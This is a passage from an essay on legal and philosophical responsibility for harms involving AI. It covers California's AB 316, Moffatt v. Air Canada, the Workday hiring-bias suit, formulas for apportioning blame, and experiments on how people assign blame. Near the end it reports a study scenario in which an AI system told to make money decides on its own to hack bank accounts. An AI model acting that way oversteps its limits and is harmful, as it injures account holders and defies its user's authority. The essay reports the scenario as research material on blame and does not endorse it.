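California took a much smaller step. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) keeps the ordinary rule that people must pay for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), however, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so it would probably cover the benefits model.

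Medsker and Virmani explain why it is misleading for a developer to blame "autonomous behaviour" for a deleted database. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without a prompt at every step. Kant used the word for a rational being's ability to give itself moral law. The developer's system is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the excuse would need it to be autonomous in Kant's. People still decided what the system could access and when to switch it on.

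The law doesn't impose strict liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer can't argue in a California court that its model acted alone, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have predicted what the model did. Defendants can therefore still use Matthias's argument to dispute foreseeability. This seems right for a law about negligence, and it means the ban will matter most when the defendant has no better defence.

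Connecticut has a similar rule. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers there have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on automated hiring technology. The state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee that the employer will win.

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page explaining that they could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline refused to give a partial refund.

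In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

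To prove negligence, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. But it didn't identify a careless employee or say how the airline should have tested the chatbot. In practice, that comes close to strict liability, at least when a company's own page contradicts its chatbot. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and a mistake that was harder to prevent might lead to a different result.

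### Can a software vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that American employment discrimination laws didn't apply to it because it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. The court reasoned that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the work.

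The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using the tool do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, no one would be. The law would then create a responsibility gap, because the vendor is plainly to blame morally.

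The court also said that a software company is not an employer's agent if its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire, as when an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others, and at this early stage the court had to accept his factual allegations as true. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. It allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group and do not require proof of intent.

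In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law proceed, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The next month, she denied Workday an early appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims based on age, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

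More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to split them up and to reject wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. According to Workday, applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and it has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

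Montgomery sees Air Canada and Workday as both shifting responsibility: the airline attributed the mistake to its software, while Workday attributes the rejections to its customers' staff. The comparison is a little unfair to Workday, whose claim could be true of some employers. A recruiter who reads every application in the order the software suggests has made her own decisions, but if the employer never looks at low-ranked applicants, as with the 950 applicants mentioned earlier, the vendor's tool has rejected them.

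### Who holds the evidence?

An organisation can be liable for a decision that it can't reconstruct. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, which Piernot wrote for the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, describes decisions that pass through a chain of models, data sources and business rules controlled by different companies. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, settings, thresholds or retrieved documents. After an update, they may be unable to find out which version produced a disputed result.

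In the benefits office example, the city might know only that the model recommended "stop" on 3 March. If the developer replaced that version of the model in April, neither the city nor the developer could rerun the claimant's case with her correct earnings, and the city could not give her the explanation it owed her.

Courts can make the organisation bear the risk of missing evidence. The EU's product directive does this with its presumptions of defect, and the tribunal did something similar for Moffatt. Air Canada provided no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way before taxes and charges. A benefits tribunal could likewise restore a claimant's payments if the office can't show why it stopped them, though she still wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

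Logging duties address the problem earlier. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties, among others. Even once they apply, six months may be too short. Under the product directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, so a company could lawfully delete a log long before she needed it.

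The office should therefore keep its records for as long as a claimant can appeal or sue. The record of each decision should include the data about the claimant, the model's version, the threshold and what the caseworker saw. The city's contract should also require the developer to keep old versions of the model, because the city will have much less bargaining power once a dispute has begun.

### Who pays in the end?

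A developer may try to pass the cost to its customers by contract. The product directive forbids contracts that limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person. Companies can still recover money from one another, though a small software company can agree in advance with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer will not seek repayment. Outside product law, the city and the developer are freer to agree on who pays.

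A contract between the city and the developer needn't hurt the claimant, because she keeps her rights against the city, which can compensate her first and argue with the developer afterwards. But the contract may remove the developer's reason to fix the model. Suppose the model's errors cost claimants 600,000 a year and the city compensates them all. The contract caps the developer's share at 200,000, and a repair would cost 250,000. The developer would rather pay the 200,000, although the repair would prevent 600,000 in losses.

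The city can solve this by contributing to the repair. If it pays 100,000 and the developer pays 150,000, the city saves 300,000 in the first year and the developer saves 50,000. But the city will make that offer only if it knows about the errors and has to pay for them. A city that makes appeals difficult will receive far less than 600,000 in claims, so the repair may not seem worthwhile.

### Losses the product rules leave out

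Most of the harms in this area are lost income, refused credit and lost opportunities, which the product directive does not cover. Other laws cover some of these harms. Moffatt's loss was purely economic, and negligence law covered it. Mobley relies on discrimination law. The product directive does not affect the GDPR's separate right to compensation, so a European rejected by software in breach of Article 22 might have a claim under the GDPR. The benefits claimant can appeal under the benefit rules, and that should restore her payments without her having to prove that the model was defective.

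That is a reasonable answer for someone who knows which law to use. The Workday case shows how much harder it is for people who don't know whether a model scored them. Most of these claims therefore depend on the organisation telling people that it used a model, which takes very little effort.

### Reasons as well as money

An organisation can also pay a claim in full without explaining what went wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Moffatt won but didn't learn from the decision why the chatbot gave the wrong advice. Companies often settle claims on terms that keep the details private. A claimant who has been paid may still want to know whether the same thing will happen again.

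Supporters of organisational liability can answer that lawsuits force companies to disclose evidence, but that evidence comes late and only to people who can afford to sue. A better answer is to treat payment and explanation as separate duties, much as Kiener separates answering for a harm from being liable for it.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes something like this for medicine. Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, thinks responsibility for clinical AI is often unclear at every stage, from design and purchase to monitoring and correction. The framework proposed for hospitals and regulators sets out responsibilities across a system's life, including investigating incidents, telling patients what happened and giving them a way to seek redress. Agyei says the law doesn't already impose all of these duties.

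The same approach would work in the benefits office. The law already imposes some of the duties in this table, or soon will, and the arguments so far support the others.

| | Before use | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model on households like those it will score, disclose its error rates and build in logging | Tell the city about updates, keep old versions and fix known faults | Disclose the evidence, rerun the disputed case and warn other customers |
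| Deployer (the city) | Justify the purchase and the threshold, set up appeals and secure access to the developer's records | Tell claimants about the model, keep logs and suspend the model if errors exceed an agreed limit | Restore the payments, give reasons, compensate the claimant and look for others with the same problem |
| Manager | Set a caseload that leaves time to read each file, and train the caseworkers | Test whether caseworkers catch planted errors, and protect those who override the model | Find out what went wrong and change the caseload or the procedure |
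| Reviewer (the caseworker) | Learn the benefit rules and the model's usual mistakes | Read the evidence, override the model when the file contradicts it and report any lack of time | Explain honestly what they read and why they approved the decision |

The city has to do the most after a claimant is harmed because it stopped her payments and she already knows where to find it. She shouldn't have to work out whether the developer, the manager or the caseworker failed before she gets her money back. The caseworker's duties also depend on the manager's. Someone with 100 files a day can't read them all properly, and a caseworker who has reported the problem has done much of what the job allows.

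## Whether shares of responsibility can be calculated

The city can pay the claimant in full and still disagree with the developer about how much each of them contributed to her loss. Computer scientists, economists and engineers have proposed formulas for calculating these shares. The three best-known give different shares for the same stopped payment.

### How close a contribution was to being decisive

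Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of his six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If he wins 11–0, none of them could have, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other changes that would have made one person's vote decisive. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is

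1/(k + 1).

At 6–5, k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. At 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch first, so each scores 1/6.

Suppose the caseworker would have stopped the claimant's payments only if the screen showed "stop". The claimant would then have kept her income if either the model's flag or the caseworker's approval had been missing, so each scores 1. Now suppose two caseworkers review every flagged file, either one's approval is enough to stop payments, and both approve. Neither approval is decisive, but each would be if the other caseworker refused, so k is 1 and each caseworker scores 1/2. The flag still scores 1.

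These scores are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. They also treat all necessary contributions alike. The engineer who trained the model, the manager who bought it and the technician who connected the office to the internet each score 1 if her payments would have continued without their work. Chockler and Halpern accept that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. However, Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that, in experiments with groups, the measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a test of whether each person's action changed the result.

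### What someone had reason to expect

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

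A caseworker who knows that 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong has a degree of blame of 0.05 for cutting off this claimant. One who believes that the model never makes mistakes has a degree of 0. Calculating blame only from actual beliefs would reward ignorance, so Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what the person should have believed. They imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor actually believed, but high given what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and testing the patient. The formula can use either set of beliefs, so a court would have to choose between them.

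The answer also depends on which harm one asks about. Suppose the caseworker approves 50 recommendations to stop in one day, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the manager could have prevented every wrongful stop by giving claimants time to reply first. The chance that at least one recommendation is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The manager's degree of blame is then 0.05 for this claimant's loss, but about 0.92 for the fact that some entitled household lost its income that day.

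Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. We don't usually blame someone for failing to save a stranger if the only way was to die in his place. They compare what a person did with each alternative and calculate

(increase in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

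The person's blameworthiness is the highest result among the alternatives. A larger N makes cost count less as an excuse.

For example, say that approving the claimant's file after five minutes carries a 5 percent chance of wrongly cutting her off, and that another 25 minutes of work would reduce this to 1 percent. If N is 50 minutes, the caseworker's blameworthiness is 0.04 × (50 − 25)/50 = 0.02. If N is 100 minutes, it is 0.03. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the choice of N somewhat subjective. The choice matters much less when the claimant's payslip is already open on the screen. If the caseworker should then be 95 percent sure that cutting her off is wrong, and overriding takes no extra time, blameworthiness is 0.95 whatever N is.

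### Dividing a fixed total

Both measures can give everyone a score near zero for a harm they could easily have prevented together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each overfishes because he expects ten others to do it anyway. The fish die out, but no single fisherman made much difference to that outcome.

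The same could happen among 20 caseworkers who know that their workload is causing errors. If the manager would reduce the workload only after ten complaints, and each caseworker expects the others to keep quiet, each one's silence has almost no effect on whether it is reduced. Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how blameworthy the group is, which depends on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. They then divide that blame among the members using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the caseworkers could easily have organised a joint complaint, the group's score is close to 1 and each caseworker's share is close to 1/20. If their shifts never overlapped and they could not contact one another, both numbers would be much lower.

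To find a Shapley value, imagine the parties joining one at a time, and record how much harm each one adds on joining. Then average over every possible order:

share of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

Here n is the number of parties, P is the group that has already joined when i arrives, and v(P) is the harm that this group would have caused on its own. The sum runs over all n! orders.

One model and one caseworker can join in two orders. If the model joins first, it adds nothing, because a flag without an approval stops no payments, and the caseworker then completes the harm. In the other order, the model completes it, so each gets a 1/2 share of the responsibility.

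With two caseworkers, A and B, either of whom can approve the flag, there are six orders.

| Order of joining | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Model, A, B | A |
| Model, B, A | B |
| A, model, B | Model |
| B, model, A | Model |
| A, B, model | Model |
| B, A, model | Model |

The model's share is 2/3, and each caseworker's is 1/6. Hiring B reduced A's share from 1/2 to 1/6, although A did the same work just as badly. Chockler and Halpern's score for A also falls, from 1 to 1/2. They acknowledge that American law on civil wrongs often rejects this way of thinking, since one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink just because someone else also did wrong.

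The Shapley value has a good mathematical defence, because it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole, parties who make the same difference get the same share, and each share depends only on the difference that party makes. But someone has to decide who counts as a party. If an investigator lists the developer's data, training and testing teams separately, and the harm required all three teams, the caseworker's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, even though the facts of the claimant's case are the same.

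### How much the caseworker adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how far the final results depend on the person rather than the machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's recommendation. The human share is the uncertainty about the result that remains for someone who already knows the recommendation, divided by the total uncertainty:

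H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

On the day described earlier, the model made 50 recommendations to stop and 50 to continue, and the caseworker overrode one of each. Half the final decisions were still to stop, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knew the recommendation could predict the decision correctly 98 percent of the time. The caseworker's share is the remaining uncertainty, −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14. If the caseworker agreed with only 80 percent of the recommendations of each kind, the share would be about 0.72.

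Douer and Meyer also calculated the human share of responsibility for an ideally rational person who makes the final decision whether a weapon fires. As the machine gets better at recognising targets, that person should rely on it more. In their calculations, the human share fell below 20 percent once the machine's ability to tell targets from other objects was more than double the person's. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may make the final decision and still have little effect on what happens. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found a similar pattern in actual behaviour, with participants tending to contribute less when they supervised automated decisions than when the automation only advised them.

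A low share is therefore a useful warning about how a job works, but a high share does not show that the work is done well. A perfect reviewer who overrode exactly the 5 percent of recommendations that were wrong would have a share of about 0.29. A caseworker who ignored the files and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, because the model's output would not help predict the result. A caseworker who approved everything without looking would have a share of 0, as would one who always did the opposite of what the model recommended.

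The share is also an average over many similar cases, so it can't describe the claimant's case alone. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two further measures for a single event. One compares how much the person's own information and the machine's information contributed to the probability the person should have reached. The other scores how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. If U is the expected value of an action, its reasonableness is

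e^(U(chosen action) − U(best action)),

so the best available action always scores 1. In their example, a machine's alert alone implies a 72 percent chance of a real signal, but the person's own observation points so strongly the other way that the combined chance is only 8 percent. The person ignores the alert, and the signal turns out to be real. Ignoring it still scores 1.

Suppose the evidence in a claimant's file gives a 70 percent chance that she is ineligible. If wrongly cutting off a household counts as a loss of 9 and wrongly paying one counts as a loss of 1, stopping her payments has an expected value of −2.7 and continuing them −0.7. Stopping scores e⁻², or about 0.14. If the two mistakes are equally bad, stopping scores 1. Using the measure therefore requires the same judgement about values as setting the threshold did. The score also depends on the units used for the losses.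 Multiplying both losses by ten leaves the city's priorities unchanged, but the score for stopping falls from 0.14 to almost zero.

### Why the answers differ

| | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value | Douer and Meyer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How close a contribution was to being decisive | A party's share of a fixed total | How much the results depend on the person beyond the machine's output |
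| What it requires | The facts of one case and what would have happened otherwise | The harm each combination of parties would have caused | Records or good estimates covering many similar cases |
| Flag and one approval | 1 for the model, 1 for the caseworker | 1/2 each | 0.14 for the caseworker at 98 percent agreement, 0.72 at 80 percent |
| Flag and two approvals, either sufficient | 1 for the model, 1/2 for each caseworker | 2/3 for the model, 1/6 for each caseworker | Depends on how often the caseworkers override the model |

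The caseworker's scores of 1, 1/2 and 0.14 are consistent because they measure different things. The 1 reflects that the approval was decisive in the claimant's case, the 1/2 that it was one of two things her loss required, and the 0.14 that approvals in that office rarely depart from the recommendation. Douer and Meyer rejected the 1/(k + 1) formula for their purpose because it describes one known set of actions, while a system designer needs an average over future cases. A lawyer asking about one claimant needs a score for the actions in that case.

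### What the calculations leave out

Two different caseworkers could have the same 0.14. One has five minutes per file, reads as much as possible and has complained about the workload. The other has half an hour per file and spends most of it on the phone. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what each was supposed to do and had time to do. Douer and Meyer call this role responsibility and say plainly that they are measuring something else.

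The formulas also treat the working arrangements as fixed. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation, the extra 25 minutes partly excused the caseworker. The manager made those minutes hard to find by assigning 100 files a day, but the formula includes only the burden of the extra time, not who imposed it. An investigator could add the manager as another party, but she would first have to suspect that the workload mattered and then decide what workload would have been acceptable.

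Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, try to build some of these standards into the method. They object that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task, and that existing measures use actual probabilities instead of what a responsible system should consider. Their framework covers systems that decide most cases alone and pass uncertain ones to a person. The person is responsible for an error only if the system asked for help and the person would have made the same error working alone. Otherwise, responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the handoff mechanism.

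Naming the designer is an improvement. But in the careful office, the framework would make the caseworker responsible for the undetectable payroll mistake just because the model had passed the file on. It also assumes that a person asked for help will avoid any error she would have avoided alone, which automation bias makes doubtful. Qi and colleagues chose these rules for assigning responsibility, and the mathematics used to apply them can't justify them.

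*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) is about "contribution dissolution", in which human and AI contributions blend until nobody can separate them by looking at the result. A person may write every sentence of a document whose central idea came from a chatbot, or a chatbot may write most of the text while following the person's plan. Records of the process can show some of this influence. But Ye argues that even better records would only provide evidence about responsibility, and could not determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who must answer when it causes harm.

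Ye's main example is a researcher who reviews a paper for a conference. A criticism that a model suggested may be acceptable if the reviewer has checked it, agrees with it and can defend it, but not if she can't explain it. The record of where the criticism came from could be identical in both cases. Ye therefore proposes that institutions identify the judgements that a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct. In the benefits office, these might include the threshold and each decision to reject an appeal. This position paper relies on two illustrative cases, so it doesn't show that such checkpoints work. A caseworker could be as careless in promising to stand behind a decision as in clicking "approve".

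Ye also gives a practical reason to distrust the records, citing a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. If caseworkers expect their logs to be used against them, some will consult a chatbot on their own phones, and any share of responsibility calculated from the logs will be wrong.

### Failures in teams of AI agents

Engineers face a narrower version of this problem when several AI agents work on a task together and fail. Suppose one agent reads the claimant's payslip, a second calculates her income and a third recommends what to do. The first misreads 1,400 as 1,900, so the third recommends stopping her payments. The first agent made the mistake, but it becomes visible in the third agent's work.

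Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent and step at fault in each. The best of their three automated methods identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. The tests used models from early 2025, so current models may do better. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the low accuracy of earlier methods to their reliance on correlations, which leads them to label symptoms of a failure as its causes.

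One remedy is to run the task again. The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the system redo that step and everything after it, and repeats this many times. It identifies the last step at which a new attempt could rescue the task. If redoing the payslip reading usually saves the claimant's income, but redoing the calculation from the wrong figure never does, the case went wrong at the misreading. Picking one step would be misleading when two share responsibility, so the paper uses the Shapley value, which gives each step 0.5 if they share the failure evenly.

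The results of these reruns still depend on people's choices. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's contribution depends on how the workflow connects it to the others, and that the scores are only as stable as the evaluator that judges the results. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) show how to compute stable strategies for agents that trade off responsibility against reward. Organisations could make the same trade-off. For example, a company might add an approver who did nothing useful if lowering its share of responsibility saved it money.

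*MACIE* (2025), which describes another tool for explaining what groups of agents do, warns that causal attribution alone cannot establish moral or legal responsibility, because human oversight, intent and context also matter. A developer who learns that the payslip reader failed knows what to repair, but the claimant would still want to know why the office let an agent's reading of a payslip stop her income before anyone had shown her the figure.

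### Where a number is useful

When damages have to be divided, a formula can be better than a guess. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, imagine three firms that carelessly pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, where anything above 75 units kills the fish. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without a defendant's act. Only the first firm is a cause under that test, because the fish would still have died if just one of the other two had poured nothing. Under the Shapley value formula, the first firm pays 2/3 of the damages and the others pay 1/6 each, which seems much fairer.

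Ferey and Dehez suggest using the value as a benchmark when one wrongdoer has already paid the victim and wants contributions from the rest. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) recommends it for dividing compensation among firms that formed a cartel. In both settings, the calculation covers only parties already found to have done wrong, so it would never include the technician who connected the office to the internet.

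Fault can also affect the size of the shares. In a companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez show that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches a two-step process in an influential summary of American law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Suppose the claimant lost 600, the city has repaid her, and the loss would not have happened unless both the city and the developer had been careless. The ordinary Shapley value makes each responsible for 300. In the weighted version, the court has to set the weights. If it considers the developer twice as much at fault, the developer's share is 400 and the city's is 200.

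A calculation can also help when nobody knows which errors a fault caused. Suppose a bad update raises the number of wrongly stopped payments from five a week to eight, and five of the eight would have been stopped anyway. Each of the eight households then has a 3/8 chance of being one of the three extra cases. Chockler and Halpern use similar reasoning for a farmer whose insecticide makes a neighbour more likely to catch a cold. The city could compensate all eight households in full and ask the developer for 3/8 of the total.

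These shares should not limit what a victim can claim. Under joint and several liability, which Chockler and Halpern describe as a standard principle of American law, a victim can recover full damages from one wrongdoer if the other has no money.

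## Whom people blame when a person and a model err together

Unlike courts and formulas, newspapers, managers and the public mostly don't divide responsibility by stated rules, and they often decide who was at fault before anyone has investigated. If they assigned blame according to how much control each person had, they would mostly blame the manager of the careless benefits office, who set the caseload, and put little blame on the caseworker, who had five minutes per file.

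### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame often falls on the person in the caseworker's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

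In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. When the stall became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died in the crash. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing those sensors on other planes of the same model.

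Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes. She objects that the explanation tends to end there, partly because of how regulators define a failure. Under the American certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a badly designed handover looks like pilot error. A benefits office could create the same problem by treating the model as only an adviser, because every wrong recommendation a caseworker accepted would then count as the caseworker's mistake.

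Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of seeing the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

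### Two drivers and one crash

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

In some versions, only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed that driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, with 786 people, the mistake raised the driver's blame rating by about 64 points.

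In other versions both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver by doing nothing. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. They also blamed the machine less when it was paired with a human. As the main driver, it scored 68 when another machine was on standby and 57 when a person was, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

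The gap between human and machine was only 2.6 points in the most representative sample, in which 2,000 people who matched the US population read a mock newspaper report. A smaller study using similar reports had found a gap of 10.7 points. There is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

In four of the five studies, the ratings for a driver who was driving and one who was standing by differed by less than 2 points. This gives Elish some support, because someone who only monitors a car has less control over it than someone who drives it. But the standby driver also had the last chance to prevent the crash, which is a good reason to blame them.

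### A loan officer with an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared people working with an AI system to people working with a human colleague. Its four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, were all about teams that process bank loans.

In the first study, 302 people imagined that an audit had found their two-member team responsible for discriminatory lending. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, where 100 meant it was all theirs. Those with a human colleague gave themselves 41 on average, and those with an AI partner gave themselves 48. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24).

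The other three studies found larger gaps of about 9 to 14 points, with d between 0.40 and 0.71. The effect appeared whether participants judged themselves or someone else, and whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only misfiled paperwork. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, and this perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points in the study that measured it. Their views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the gap.

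Responsibility shifts onto the human, as Nyilasy and colleagues put it, only in comparison with a human team. In the first study, people with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. In two later studies, they gave themselves 56% and 59%.

They also treat an even split as the correct answer, since nobody knew who was at fault. That assumes an AI system can bear half the responsibility. Someone who thinks only a person can answer for a loan decision might move the slider towards the loan officer without believing she had been careless. The slider doesn't separate answerability from blame, so the result may show less bias than it seems to.

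### The same act by a human, a company or a machine

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave people a story in which a farm manager called Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee in some versions, a company in others, and a robot in the rest. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill. Stuart and Kneer analysed answers from 513 participants, each of whom read one version.

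Knowledge mattered most, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation in blame with the other factors set aside, while the type of agent accounted for about 4 percent. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than either. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when, by luck, no one did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible, but they did not test this explanation.

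Participants blamed the AI more than the user in the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In the scenario, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system decided on its own to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A second study repeated this with similar results and added a version in which the user ordered the hacking. In that version, the user's blame was rated at 87 and the AI's at 47.

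The third study swapped the roles. A person who chose to hack after an AI told him to make money received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. An AI that ordered a person to hack received 57, compared with 87 for a person who gave that order to an AI. People considered who had chosen the crime, but they blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice.

How much people blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the blame ratings for a user who had only asked for money, but left the AI's largely unchanged. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, lowered that user's rating from 50 to 28. People may therefore blame a caseworker more when a news report mentions only the caseworker and a model than when it also names the manager and the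 developer.

### What each study compared

Asking simply whether people blame humans or machines more gives contradictory answers, because the researchers compared different things.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
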